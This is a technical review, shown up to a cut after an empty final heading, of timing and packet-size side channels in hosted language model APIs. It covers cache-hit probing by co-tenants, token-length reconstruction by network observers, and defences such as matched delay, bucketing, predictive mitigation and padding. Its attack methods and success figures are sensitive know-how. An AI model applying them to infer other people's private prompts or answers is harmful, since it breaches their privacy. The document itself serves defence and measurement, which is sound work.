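# Defences against timing side channels in hosted language model APIs, and what they cost

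## How a language model service's timing comes to depend on private text

A timing side channel lets someone learn private data from the timing of a system's responses. Attackers have long recovered encryption keys by measuring how long a computation takes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new target. Most people use these models through a hosted service, which processes their text in a company's data centre alongside other customers' text and returns the answer over an encrypted connection. The speed at which the answer arrives and the size of the packets that carry it both depend partly on what the text contains. A person who measures either one can learn something about the conversation, such as its topic or language, without breaking the encryption.

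Ordinary timing attacks are hard to carry out remotely because the timing differences they measure are tiny, often around a microsecond. But Carlini and Nasr (2024) point out in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that a language model often takes a fraction of a second to produce a single word or part of a word, which makes the differences large enough to measure over the internet.

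Most of these timing differences come from optimisations that make the service cheaper or faster. A provider could remove them by turning the optimisations off, but it would then need more hardware, or its customers would wait longer. Researchers working on defences mostly try to keep the benefits of the optimisations while hiding the timing differences, and some leaks can be closed with much less extra hardware or delay than others.

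### The wait for the first token

Suppose a customer pastes in a long contract and asks a question about it. The request first reaches a gateway, a server between clients and the processors (GPUs) that run the model. Large services run several copies of the model, called instances, each with its own GPUs and queue. The gateway picks an instance and adds the request to that instance's queue.

When the request's turn comes, the model begins the first stage of computation, called prefill. It processes all of the prompt's tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. At each layer of the network, it also computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens to find and retrieve the relevant parts of the earlier text. A longer prompt requires more of this computation.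 The time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first token of the answer.

An instance usually serves several customers at once, because a single request leaves much of a GPU's capacity unused. The serving software groups requests into a batch, which the GPU processes together in one step. Under continuous batching, the software reassembles the batch before every step, so a new request can join as soon as there is room and a finished one leaves immediately. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) read the code and documentation of ten schedulers from widely used serving software. All ten worked in steps and, by default, admitted waiting requests in order of arrival. Each step has a budget of tokens, with fixed defaults ranging from 768 to 16,384. Requests that are already producing an answer take one token each, a partly processed prompt takes what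 it still needs, and waiting prompts fill whatever is left. The software splits a prompt that exceeds the budget across several steps.

This makes it possible to write the wait down exactly. For a request $x$, Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, give the time to first token as

$$T_x = g_x + r_x + \sum_{k \in W_x} d_k + \sum_{k \in E_x} d_k$$

where $g_x$ is the time spent at the gateway and on the network, $r_x$ is what remains of the step that is running when the request arrives, and $d_k$ is the duration of step $k$. $W_x$ is the set of steps that start while the request waits, and $E_x$ the set of steps from the first one that works on its prompt to the one that produces its first token. The middle terms depend on what other people have sent. The last sum depends mainly on the customer's own prompt, but not entirely, because the duration of a step depends on everything in the batch.

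Prefix caching shortens prefill. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions, a shared document, or the earlier turns of a conversation. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with identical openings have identical keys and values for the opening. The software can store these in a prefix cache and compute only the remainder when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. A request whose prefix is already in the cache, called a hit, is answered sooner than a miss, which has to go through prefill in full. The match has to start at the first token (Yan and Zhang, 2026, *Mirage*), so a single changed word near the top of a prompt prevents reuse of the cache for everything after it.

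Sun and Xiao ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one L40S, a mid-range data-centre GPU, and found that a full step of 2,048 tokens took about 156 milliseconds. At that rate, a 10,000-token prompt needs five steps and roughly three quarters of a second. If the first 8,000 tokens are in the cache, the other 2,000 fit into one step and the first token is ready in about 0.15 seconds. These estimates ignore queueing and the fact that tokens deep in a long prompt take somewhat longer to process than early ones. Measurements in *CacheSolidarity* (2026), a paper on protecting shared caches, show that the gap between hits and misses grows with the length of the shared prefix and fades when the service is busy, because queueing then makes up most of the delay.

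Cache hits can affect how long a request waits in two further ways. Many gateways send a request to the instance that already holds its prefix, so a hit may join a different queue than a miss would. The serving engine SGLang has a scheduling policy that serves requests with the longest cached prefix first, so a hit can overtake earlier requests.

Providers have good reason to use caches even though caching makes response times depend on private text. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for Claude's prompt caching of up to 90% lower cost and up to 85% lower latency on long prompts. Some applications add a semantic cache, which reuses a stored answer when a new question means roughly the same as an old one. With one such product, a cache hit made responses 2 to 10 times faster.

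### The rest of the answer

After the first token, the model produces the remaining tokens step by step, because each one depends on all the earlier ones. This stage is called decode. Most chat services stream the answer, sending each token, or a few at a time, as soon as the model has produced it. Streaming does not reduce the computation, but it lets users start reading without waiting for the complete answer, which can take several seconds. It also exposes the pace of decode to anyone who can watch the connection.

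The gap between one received token and the next is the inter-token latency. For an answer of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{total duration} = \text{time to first token} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{(inter-token latency)}_i$$

In the simplest form of decoding, the gaps between tokens are fairly even, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) observe in *Time Will Tell* that total duration can therefore stand in for the token count, even when the service does not stream. The count can hint at the language of the text, because software that splits text into tokens usually learns to do so from mostly English text, and some less common languages need up to 13 times as many tokens as English for the same task. It can also hint at how a model classified a text, because models that classify texts and explain their choice tend to write longer explanations for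 some categories than for others.

Speculative decoding makes the gaps uneven. It works because a large model can check several proposed tokens in one pass much faster than it can write them one after another. In the basic version that Carlini and Nasr describe, a small model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks the draft in one pass and accepts the tokens before the first one it rejects. The small model resumes drafting from that point. Other versions take the proposed tokens from a store of existing text or from the large model's earlier output.

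The model accepts more guesses when the text is more predictable. For example, what follows "1 + 2 =" is easier to guess than what follows "log(53.5) =". If each round of checking takes 40 milliseconds, a passage that gains four tokens per round comes out at 100 tokens a second, while a passage where every guess fails gains one token per round and comes out at 25. The server also usually sends the tokens from one round together, so predictable passages produce larger packets. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) report in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* that speculative decoding speeds up inference by a factor of 2 to 5 without making the model less accurate, which explains why providers want it.

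Many optimisations speed up every input alike, so they don't make timing depend on the text. Carlini and Nasr list quantization, which does the arithmetic at lower precision, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Timing does depend on the text when a method reduces the average response time by doing less work on easy text.

Other customers' requests also affect the gaps between tokens. Nobody in a batch receives a token until the step ends, so if prefill and decode share a step, one customer's long prompt can briefly slow another's stream. Some providers run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, which keeps new prompts out of the steps that produce other customers' answers.

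### What encryption leaves visible

Connections to these services use TLS, the protocol that also protects web browsing. TLS keeps the content of a message secret and prevents anyone from altering it unnoticed. It does much less for the size. TLS cuts data into records, and each record carries its length in an unencrypted header. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, defines that length as a sum:

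$$\text{record length} = \text{content} + \text{padding} + 1 + \text{cipher overhead}$$

The single extra byte marks the type of content. Padding is optional and is added only if the sender requests it. Without padding, a given cipher produces ciphertext as long as the plaintext plus a constant. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) starts from this rule.

Packet size may reveal little about a one-megabyte web page, but it reveals a good deal about the output of a model that sends one token per packet. If the formatting around the token stays the same, a nine-letter English token makes a packet six bytes longer than a three-letter one does, and subtracting the fixed overhead gives the length of each token. Someone who observes the whole stream learns the length of every token in order. When a packet holds several tokens, the observer learns only their combined length.

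Stronger encryption would not help, because the length of even a perfect cipher's output follows the length of its input. TLS also leaves timing unchanged, since the server encrypts and sends each token as soon as the model produces it. Rescorla states in the TLS standard that the protocol has no specific defence against this kind of analysis. It does provide padding and empty records that can serve as cover traffic, but leaves application developers to decide when to use them. Rescorla also warns that robust defences will probably slow transmission and increase the volume of traffic.

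### Two attackers

The first kind of attacker is a network observer, who can see a victim's encrypted packets but cannot decrypt them. This could be an internet provider, a government agency with access to the provider's equipment, the owner of a compromised router, or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. The observer can tell from the network addresses which service the victim is using. They can also see the size of the upload, when the first packet of the answer arrives, and the size and arrival time of each later packet. They cannot directly see the cache or the queue.

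A network observer normally prepares an attack by using the service as a customer. They send many prompts on the subject of interest, record the resulting traffic patterns, and train a classifier to recognise similar patterns in other customers' traffic. This works because the same model and serving software produce the responses in both cases.

The second kind is a co-tenant, an ordinary customer of the same service who times their own requests. A co-tenant can't see a victim's packets, but can choose what prompts to send and when. To find out whether somebody has recently sent a certain text, the co-tenant sends a prompt that begins with it. If the first token arrives early, the text was probably already in the cache. Repeating the test can spoil it, because the first attempt places the guessed text in the cache and later attempts will find it there whether or not the victim sent it. Timing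 may not be necessary, since some services report the number of cached tokens with each answer or charge less for them. Commercial providers now generally limit cache sharing to a single account or organisation, which prevents outsiders from running this test, but other users of the same account still can.

A co-tenant may also learn from the timing of requests unrelated to the guessed text. When a cache hit skips some work, the requests queued behind it start sooner. On an otherwise idle L40S GPU, Sun and Xiao found that a hit on 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

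It is less clear whether a customer of a large commercial service can notice such shifts. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao sent prompts of 98,000 to 131,000 tokens to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs and checked whether the extra load affected the first-token times of other, very short requests. They could not distinguish any effect from measurement noise. This is reassuring about the placements and models they tested, but a smaller deployment with one or two instances is closer to the laboratory case.

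### The signals and the savings behind them

The table lists what each attacker can measure and which optimisation makes the measurement informative. A provider that disables any of these optimisations loses the efficiency it brings. Without speculative decoding, inference could take two to five times as long, according to Wei and colleagues' figures. Without a prefix cache, the GPUs would recompute the same standing instructions for every request.

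| Signal | Who can observe it | What it depends on | Optimisation that causes it | What that optimisation saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet size | Network observer | Length of each token in bytes; number of accepted guesses | Streaming; speculative decoding | The reader's wait; decode time |
| Inter-token latency | Network observer, on the victim's stream; co-tenant, on their own | How predictable the text is; other requests in the batch | Speculative decoding; continuous batching | Decode time; GPU capacity |
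| Total duration | Network observer, even without streaming | Number of tokens in the answer | Stopping as soon as the answer is complete | GPU time on tokens nobody needs |
| Time to first token | Network observer, on the victim's request; co-tenant, on their own | Prompt length; hit or miss; work ahead in the queue | Prefix caching; routing to the instance that holds the prefix; continuous batching | Repeated prefill; GPU capacity |
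| Order of responses | Co-tenant, among their own requests | Which of those requests hit | Serving the longest cached prefix first | Prefill, by using stored prefixes before the cache discards them |

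## What it takes to hide a time difference

A co-tenant can probe the cache for another customer's text by measuring the time to first token. Hits tend to come back sooner than misses, but both vary with the load on the service, so some misses arrive before some hits. The attacker therefore has to guess from the time whether a probe was a hit, and a defence succeeds to the extent that it brings the guesses closer to chance.

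### Measuring the leak

An attacker's strategy comes down to choosing a set $A$ of times and guessing "hit" whenever the measured time falls in it. Write $P_h(A)$ for the share of hits that fall in the set and $P_m(A)$ for the share of misses. If hits and misses are equally likely, the guess is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P_h(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - P_m(A)\bigr) = \frac{1 + P_h(A) - P_m(A)}{2}$$

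The best strategy makes the difference $P_h(A) - P_m(A)$ as large as possible. Statisticians call that largest difference the total variation distance between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_h, P_m) = \sup_A \,\bigl|P_h(A) - P_m(A)\bigr|$$

If this distance, called the attacker's advantage, is at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker guesses right with probability at most $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. For example, if 70% of hits and 20% of misses arrive within 0.3 seconds, an attacker who guesses "hit" within that time and "miss" otherwise is right 75% of the time, so the advantage is at least 0.5. The advantage is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

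The definition covers every possible classifier, including ones nobody has built yet, but an experiment can only test particular classifiers on a limited sample, and a better classifier might find more. Chance also limits what an experiment can rule out. Sun and Xiao simulated their own test with no difference between hits and misses. With 1,000 measurements of each, the 95% upper bound on the advantage still exceeded 0.088 in one in twenty simulated runs. With 7,400 of each, it exceeded 0.029 in the same share of runs. A small test that finds no leak therefore can't rule out a modest one.

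If several probes do not affect one another's timing, their joint advantage is at most the sum of their separate advantages. Ten such probes against a defence with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ therefore give an advantage of at most 0.1.

### Constant work and constant release times

A provider can reduce an attacker's advantage by doing the same work in both cases, by holding answers until a time that does not depend on the secret, or by adding random delay.

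Cryptographic software usually prevents timing attacks by doing the same work whatever the key is. Kocher (1996) showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that attackers could recover secret keys from the time a computer took to use them. He described making every operation take the same time as the most obvious protection. Programmers now call code "constant-time" if neither its sequence of instructions nor the memory locations it reads depend on the key, though its running time may still vary for other reasons.

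This works for encryption partly because the programs are simple. Wei, Harris and colleagues note in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* that these programs use short loops whose length depends only on the number of bits in the key. The encryption routines they timed finished in under a millisecond. Larger programs read files, wait for the network and process inputs of very different sizes. According to *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024), a program that analyses a dataset must either discard data above some limit or reveal an upper bound on how much data it accepts. It must also stretch every fast computation to the length of the slowest one.

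For a language model, constant work would mean running prefill on the whole prompt even when most of it is in the cache, so the provider would pay for the cache and get no benefit from it.

A constant release time is a weaker requirement. The server finishes the fast computation early, and the gateway holds the result until a set time. As Sun and Xiao point out, holding a token uses no GPU time, so a fully loaded service can still process as many requests per second. But customers wait longer, which can lower goodput, the rate of requests completed within a stated latency limit. If the limit is half a second and the gateway holds answers for a second, goodput is zero however fast the GPUs are.

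The weaker requirement also gives weaker protection. Kocher warned that even when a timer delays the result, a change in power consumption or responsiveness may still reveal when the work ends. Similarly, if a shared language model service holds back the first token of a cache hit, the requests queued behind it can still start sooner.

### Why random delay is weak

Random delay is easy to add and does not require knowing how long a request should take, but an attacker can average it out over many measurements.

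Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between hits and misses, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a measurement, including the added delay. An attacker who takes $n$ independent measurements of the same case and averages them still sees a gap of $\Delta$, but the standard deviation of the average is only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attacker puts a threshold halfway between the hit average and the miss average. If the noise is roughly normal, the probability of error in each direction is

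$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting this to 5%, which corresponds to $\Phi(-1.645)$, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.645\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 10.8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Sun and Xiao estimate that the average hit in their tests would need 255 to 321 milliseconds of delay to look like a miss. If the gap is 270 milliseconds and the provider adds random delay with a standard deviation of 1 second, a single measurement gives the attacker an advantage of about 0.11, which means guessing right about 55% of the time. After $10.8 \times (1/0.27)^2 \approx 148$ measurements, the attacker is wrong about only 5% of hits and 5% of misses, an advantage of 0.9. Doubling the standard deviation would raise the number of measurements to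 about 600. An attacker can send that many requests in a few minutes, while the added delay slows every request from every honest customer.

Kocher made the same argument with larger numbers. If an attacker can break a system with 1,000 measurements when its timing has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, adding normally distributed delay with a standard deviation of 1 second raises the number needed to about 10 million. He thought this was probably more than most attackers could collect, but well short of the margin cryptographers normally expect. He also noted that the added delay would have to average several seconds, because a delay cannot be negative.

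A provider could get the same standard deviation with less average delay by using an exponential distribution, which has many short delays and a few long ones. An exponential delay with a standard deviation of 1 second also averages 1 second. But the distribution has a sharp lower edge at zero delay, so the attacker can look at the fastest response instead of the average. If the service's own timing were perfectly steady, about 24% of hits would arrive before any miss could, and a dozen measurements of a hit would include at least one such response 96% of the time. The provider therefore can't assume that an attacker needs at least the 148 measurements in the earlier example, because the number depends on the shape of the noise as well as its spread.

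Experiments on other software also suggest that noise is hard to tune. Wei, Harris and colleagues trained an attacker to identify a program's secret input from its running time and counted how often the right answer was among its top three guesses. Random delays that suited a graph analysis program cut that rate from 56.5% to 17%. With the same scheme on a web browser, the attacker still succeeded 41.5% of the time. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015), which describes a system for running cloud programs on a controlled clock, notes that researchers have built timing channels that survive added noise.

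Caches make it harder to repeat a measurement, because a probe stores the text it tests for. Sending many probes at once does not get around this. Sun and Xiao sent eight probes almost simultaneously, typically within 5 to 14 milliseconds of one another. In at least 99.6% of trials, only one probe per instance had to compute the prefix, and the rest found it already cached. A burst therefore gave about 1.6 to 3.1 useful measurements on average, depending on the load and the number of instances.

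That helps a defender considerably, but it does not make random delay an adequate defence. The service eventually discards cached text to make room, and a victim's application may send the same standing instructions hundreds of times a day, so a patient attacker can collect measurements over time. To estimate how much an attacker would gain from fresh measurements, Sun and Xiao gave each probe its own victim and prefix and pooled the results. With no defence and hits on 7,168 tokens, a single probe gave an advantage of 0.41 to 0.49, while 32 pooled probes gave 0.91 to 0.97. A network observer doesn't disturb the cache by watching, so it can collect measurements as often as the victim repeats the behaviour of interest.

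### The earliest release time that hides a hit

Delay works much better when the provider chooses it to make the two distributions match. The amount of delay needed depends on the fact that a gateway can hold a token but cannot release it before the model has produced it. Sun and Xiao prove exactly what is possible under this constraint.

The result uses quantiles. The 90% quantile of the hit times, for example, is the time by which 90% of hits are ready. Write $h(u)$ and $m(u)$ for the quantiles of the ready times of hits and misses, where $u$ runs from 0 to 1, and $r(u)$ for the quantiles of a proposed common distribution of release times, $Q$. A provider can delay hits and misses alike to $Q$ exactly when

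$$r(u) \ge h(u) \quad \text{and} \quad r(u) \ge m(u) \quad \text{for every } u$$

In words, the common distribution must be at least as late as both originals at every quantile.

The condition is necessary because the gateway cannot release a token before it is ready. If half of all misses are ready by 0.52 seconds, no rule can release half of them sooner than that. The condition is also sufficient, because the gateway can find each token's quantile among tokens of its own kind, say the 30% quantile of hits, and release it at the same quantile of $Q$. The condition guarantees that this moment is never earlier than the ready time. The release times of hits and misses then both have distribution $Q$, so the attacker's advantage is zero.

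The table shows the calculation with made-up times in seconds.

| Quantile | Hit ready | Miss ready | Earliest common release | Hit waits | Miss waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the first three rows the miss is later, so the earliest common release time is the miss's time. If this held at every quantile, the target would be the miss distribution. The provider could send misses as soon as they were ready and delay only hits. No other target that hides the difference would be earlier at any quantile, so matching the slower case would add the least delay. Customers with hits would lose the faster response, but the cache would still save the provider GPU time.

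The last row is an exception, which could arise if a few hits had to wait in a busy instance's queue. Misses have to wait here too. Sun and Xiao give two other reasons why a hit might not be reliably faster: the cache may save very little time, or the rest of the prompt may take longer to process because it starts later in the text.

Hiding cache hits completely takes less delay than is commonly assumed. In the table, matching the distribution of hit times to that of miss times delays the typical hit by 0.27 seconds and the typical miss not at all. A rule that releases every response at one fixed time would have to use about 1 second, delaying the typical hit by 0.75 seconds and the typical miss by 0.48. Yan and Zhang repeat an argument from earlier work that hiding hits completely means delaying all of them to the slowest misses, which would wipe out the benefit of caching. That is true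 of the fixed-time rule, but their own defence, Mirage, draws its delays from the whole range of miss times.

The practical difficulty is knowing the distributions, which have to be right for the conditions the attacker can recognise, such as a quiet night or a busy afternoon, and not just on average over the week. If the delayed hits differ from the misses by $\beta$ in either direction, and the remaining random variation has standard deviation $\zeta$, the attacker's advantage is about $0.4\beta/\zeta$. Sun and Xiao calculate that when $\zeta$ is 10 to 30 milliseconds, $\beta$ can be only 1 to 4 milliseconds if the advantage is to stay at or below 0.05.

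### Rounding up to fixed times

A provider that can't estimate the distributions that precisely can use time buckets. The gateway rounds each release time up to the next multiple of a fixed interval, so the attacker learns only which interval the response fell into.

With half-second buckets, a hit ready at 0.55 seconds and a miss ready at 0.82 are both sent at 1.0, which hides the difference. But a hit ready at 0.25 seconds is sent at 0.5, while a miss ready at 0.52 is sent at 1.0, so the gap grows from 0.27 seconds to half a second. If ready times are spread evenly across the bucket, a boundary falls between a hit and a miss with probability $\Delta/q$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between them and $q$ is the width of the bucket. For a 270-millisecond gap, that is 54% with half-second buckets and about 7% with four-second ones. The average delay is half the bucket width, so four-second buckets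 add about 2 seconds per response.

Sun and Xiao found almost exactly this delay when they replayed timing records from their unprotected test service. The narrowest buckets they tried that kept the upper bound on the advantage at 0.10 or below for every hit length and cluster size were 4 seconds wide, and they added an average of 2.01 seconds. Releasing every first token 4 seconds after the request arrived, or as soon as it was ready if that was later, added 1.78 seconds. Predicting each request's own miss time, as their system Isonomy does, added only 0.17 seconds, because most of the delay under a cruder rule falls on requests that had no hit to hide.

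Buckets can have different widths. If a program's running times form clusters, a provider can merge neighbouring clusters by delaying the faster one and leave the rest unchanged. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) treats this as an optimisation problem in which the delays must keep the attacker's uncertainty about the secret above a chosen level without exceeding a limit on the slowdown. Finding the best fixed assignment of delays is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently.

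Bucketing also doesn't limit the total leak. A response that can fall into any of eight buckets reveals at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, but a thousand responses can reveal up to 3,000 bits. To limit the total over its lifetime, a service must make release times depend less on each individual request.

### Releasing on a predicted schedule

Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed a way to cap the total information leaked through timing. A mitigator between the service and the outside world predicts when each output should appear, using only non-secret information, and holds any output that is ready early until the predicted time. As long as the predictions are correct, an observer who knows the prediction rule learns nothing from the timing beyond the number of outputs.

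When an output is not ready by the predicted time, the mitigator misses its own deadline, which leaks some information. It then starts a new period, called an epoch, with longer predictions. In a simple version, each misprediction doubles the predicted time. If the first prediction is 0.25 seconds and a request takes 0.4, the mitigator releases the output at 0.5 seconds. It also releases later outputs after 0.5 seconds, until a request takes longer than that and the prediction rises to 1 second. Slow requests therefore delay every later request, but the longer predictions also limit the leak. Soon hardly any request misses them, and the observer learns only when the few mispredictions happened.

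Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the idea to services that answer requests from many clients. Predictions can depend on any public information, such as a request's arrival time and type. If one type of request is slow, penalising only that type avoids slowing the others, but the leak grows in proportion to the number of types, whereas penalising all types together leaks less but can be very slow. As a compromise, they let each type make a fixed number of mispredictions, $l$, that affect only itself. After that, the type shares a common penalty based on all mispredictions so far.

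For $M$ requests of $R$ types, the total leak in bits is at most

$$\log_2(M+1) \times \bigl[(R-1)(l+1) + \log_2(T_w+1) + 1\bigr]$$

where $T_w$ is the longest time a request can take, measured in units of the first prediction. The bracket limits the number of mispredictions, and the factor in front is roughly the number of bits needed to say when each one happened. With one type of request, a first prediction of 0.25 seconds and a maximum of 60 seconds, $T_w$ is 240. A thousand requests then leak at most 89 bits, compared with the 3,000 bits that eight buckets could allow. Another thousand requests add only about 9 bits.

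Zhang, Askarov and Myers tested the scheme with a proxy that sat between a browser and real websites. Loading one page took 49 requests. When the proxy sorted them into two types, the page took almost three times as long to load. With seven types, based on the host and the kind of file, it took about 30% longer. The bound on leaked information then stayed below 850 bits for 100,000 requests, or less than a hundredth of a bit per request.

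How reassuring this guarantee is depends on what the leaked bits reveal. Whether a particular prompt hit the cache is a single bit, and the guarantee does not prevent an attacker from learning several hundred such bits. Because the leak may be concentrated in the requests that matter, a bound on total bits does not limit what an attacker can learn about the one question they care about, as a bound on advantage would.

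Wei, Harris and colleagues found this kind of concentration when they applied the doubling scheme to the Chrome browser and tried to identify which of 200 websites it was loading. On average, the scheme cut the share of cases in which the right site was among the attacker's top three guesses from 69.8% to 10.7%. But for nearly 9% of the sites, the attacker still succeeded more than 90% of the time. These sites had loading times close to a point where the prediction doubled, so the scheme magnified small differences, as a bucket boundary does. Some sites were easier to identify than they had been with no defence, and it was hard to tell in advance which ones.

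Prediction also has to suit the workload. The Deterland paper argues that the running time of an ordinary cloud program is hard to predict, and that a mitigator can't tell harmless variation from variation that reveals a secret, so it delays output in both cases. Prediction is more promising for an inference server, because the server works in steps with a fixed token budget and its operator can see the queue.

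## Padding packets to hide token lengths

Packet sizes are easier to disguise than release times because a server can lengthen a message without delaying it. Several large providers now pad the messages of a streamed answer. The practice began in 2024, after researchers showed that an eavesdropper could sometimes reconstruct an answer from the lengths of its tokens.

### From token lengths to text

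Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both in the browser and through the API. These services streamed one token per packet, which exposed the length of every token. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a post from March 2024, gives an example from an answer about Portugal. The packet carrying the token "Port" was 95 bytes, and the next, carrying "ug", was 93. Subtracting the 91 bytes around each token leaves the token lengths, 4 and 2.

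Many different texts share the same sequence of token lengths. "The dog ran" and "You can try" both have token lengths of 3, 4 and 4, if the space before a word counts as part of its token. For an answer of several sentences, millions of grammatical texts can fit. Weiss and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by using a language model to translate sequences of lengths into text. They gave it context from other sentences in the answer and fine-tuned it on the target assistant's writing to make it favour that assistant's usual phrasing. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%.

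Cloudflare, which hosts models and relays requests to other providers, tried the researchers' code. Its engineers reproduced the supplied examples but found that accuracy varied enormously with other prompts and models. They also pointed out that the attacker can't check a reconstruction against the real text, so a sentence with only the conjunctions right may look as convincing as a nearly perfect one.

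### A field of random length

Cloudflare adopted the simplest defence that the researchers had suggested, which was to add a random amount of padding to each message. Its service sends every token inside a small JSON object, a piece of text made up of named fields. The engineers added a field called "p" that holds a string of random length, so a message now looks like this:

`{"response":" southern","p":"ab"}`

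The customer's software reads the "response" field and ignores the padding field, so customers didn't have to change their code. In Cloudflare's sample stream, the nine-byte token " southern" gets 2 characters of padding and the two-byte token " a" gets 29, so the message with the shorter token is 20 bytes longer.

The padding does not have to be secret, because the server encrypts it along with the token. The padding in Cloudflare's sample runs through the alphabet and the digits. A predictable string like this would shrink if something compressed the stream before encryption, so random characters are safer.

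Cloudflare turned the padding on for every customer of Workers AI (its hosting service) and AI Gateway (its relay). AI Gateway also pads answers from other companies' models, which protects the connection between Cloudflare and the customer even if the provider sends unpadded messages.

Most of the other known fixes followed the Whisper Leak research by McDonald and Bar Or, who began notifying providers in June 2025. They report that OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", and Microsoft copied it for the models it hosts on Azure. McDonald and Bar Or report that Mistral added a field called "p" that works similarly, but they do not describe xAI's fix. Other providers, which they do not name, declined to act or never replied.

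OpenAI pads by default and lets customers opt out. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Get a model response*, customers who trust the network between their application and OpenAI can set `include_obfuscation` to false to save bandwidth. The documentation of OpenAI's Ruby library gives the same default and option for the older Chat Completions interface. Microsoft's *Retrieve a model response* lists no such option for the equivalent Azure request, although that is only one of several kinds of request. McDonald and Bar Or do not mention whether Mistral's or xAI's customers can turn the protection off.

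The opt-out makes sense for an application running inside a private network. Turning padding off to save a little bandwidth is riskier when the application's users connect from outside that network. If the application passes on each token as it arrives, its connection to the user also leaks token lengths unless the developer pads that connection too. This can happen even with OpenAI's padding on, if the application forwards only the text.

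### Random and constant padding compared

Random padding obscures a message's size by adding a random amount of data, and constant-length padding makes every message the same size. *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, by Wei and colleagues, compares the two against a network observer trying to identify which of 50 medical questions a patient had asked a chatbot. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

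The chatbot used speculative decoding, and the attacker looked for the pattern of right and wrong guesses in the packet sizes. Wei and colleagues tested four schemes, which differ in where the guesses come from. LADE reuses sequences from the model's earlier output. REST looks up likely continuations in a store of text, here 120,000 past conversations. BiLD uses a small draft model, and EAGLE drafts from the large model's own internal representations. For each question, the attacker recorded the packet sizes of up to 30 answers, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on five new answers.

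Without a defence, the attacker identified the question in 100% of cases with REST, 95.2% with BiLD, 91.6% with LADE and 77.6% with EAGLE. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, when the model's wording varies little between runs. At a temperature of 1.0, the success rate ranged from 99.6% with REST to 24% with EAGLE.

This set-up favours the attacker, who knows the exact wording of every possible question. When the victims rephrased their questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% with REST and about 20% with LADE and BiLD. In a harder test, the attacker trained on a separately generated list of 50 common diseases and had to name one that shared symptoms with the victim's disease. It succeeded 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random guesses from the same list. An observer with only a rough idea of what people ask can still learn something about their health.

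Wei and colleagues tested padding on LADE, REST and BiLD at a temperature of 0.8. The length of the random padding was equally likely to be any whole number of bytes from 0 up to a maximum. The table gives the results for an attacker who knew the exact questions. The payload is the text of the tokens plus the padding.

| Padding per packet | LADE | REST | BiLD | Size of payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
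| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | 1× |
| Random, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% | 1.5–1.9× |
| Random, up to 12 bytes | 13.6% | 75.6% | 11.6% | 2–2.8× |
| Random, up to 24 bytes | 8.4% | 48% | 5.2% | 3.1–4.6× |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5.1–8.2× |
| Constant, 1,024 bytes in total | 3.2% | 2% | 2% | about 230× |

Constant padding reduces the attack's accuracy to chance. The 3.2% for LADE is 8 correct identifications out of 250, where guessing would give about 5. Random padding of up to 48 bytes brings accuracy close to chance for LADE and BiLD but leaves it far above chance for REST. With a second set of questions, which all began "What are the symptoms of", the attacker still identified 34.4% of REST's answers. REST's guesses are correct more often than those of the other two, and their pattern varies less from run to run because REST draws on a fixed store of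 text.

These figures may overstate how well random padding works. Without a defence, the attack on LADE and BiLD was considerably stronger at lower temperatures than at 0.8, so the same padding could leave more of a signal at those temperatures.

Random padding hides the lengths of individual tokens fairly well, but it hides the length of a long passage much less well because the noise averages out over many packets, as it does with random delay. Padding drawn uniformly from 0 to 48 bytes has a mean of 24 bytes and a standard deviation of about 14. Suppose an answer takes 500 packets with an average of 4.5 bytes of text each, or 2,250 bytes in all. The observer can count the packets and subtract $500 \times 24 = 12{,}000$ bytes of expected padding. This leaves an uncertainty with a standard deviation of $14.1 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 316$ bytes, so the observer learns the total length of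 the text to within about 14%.

### Several tokens in one packet

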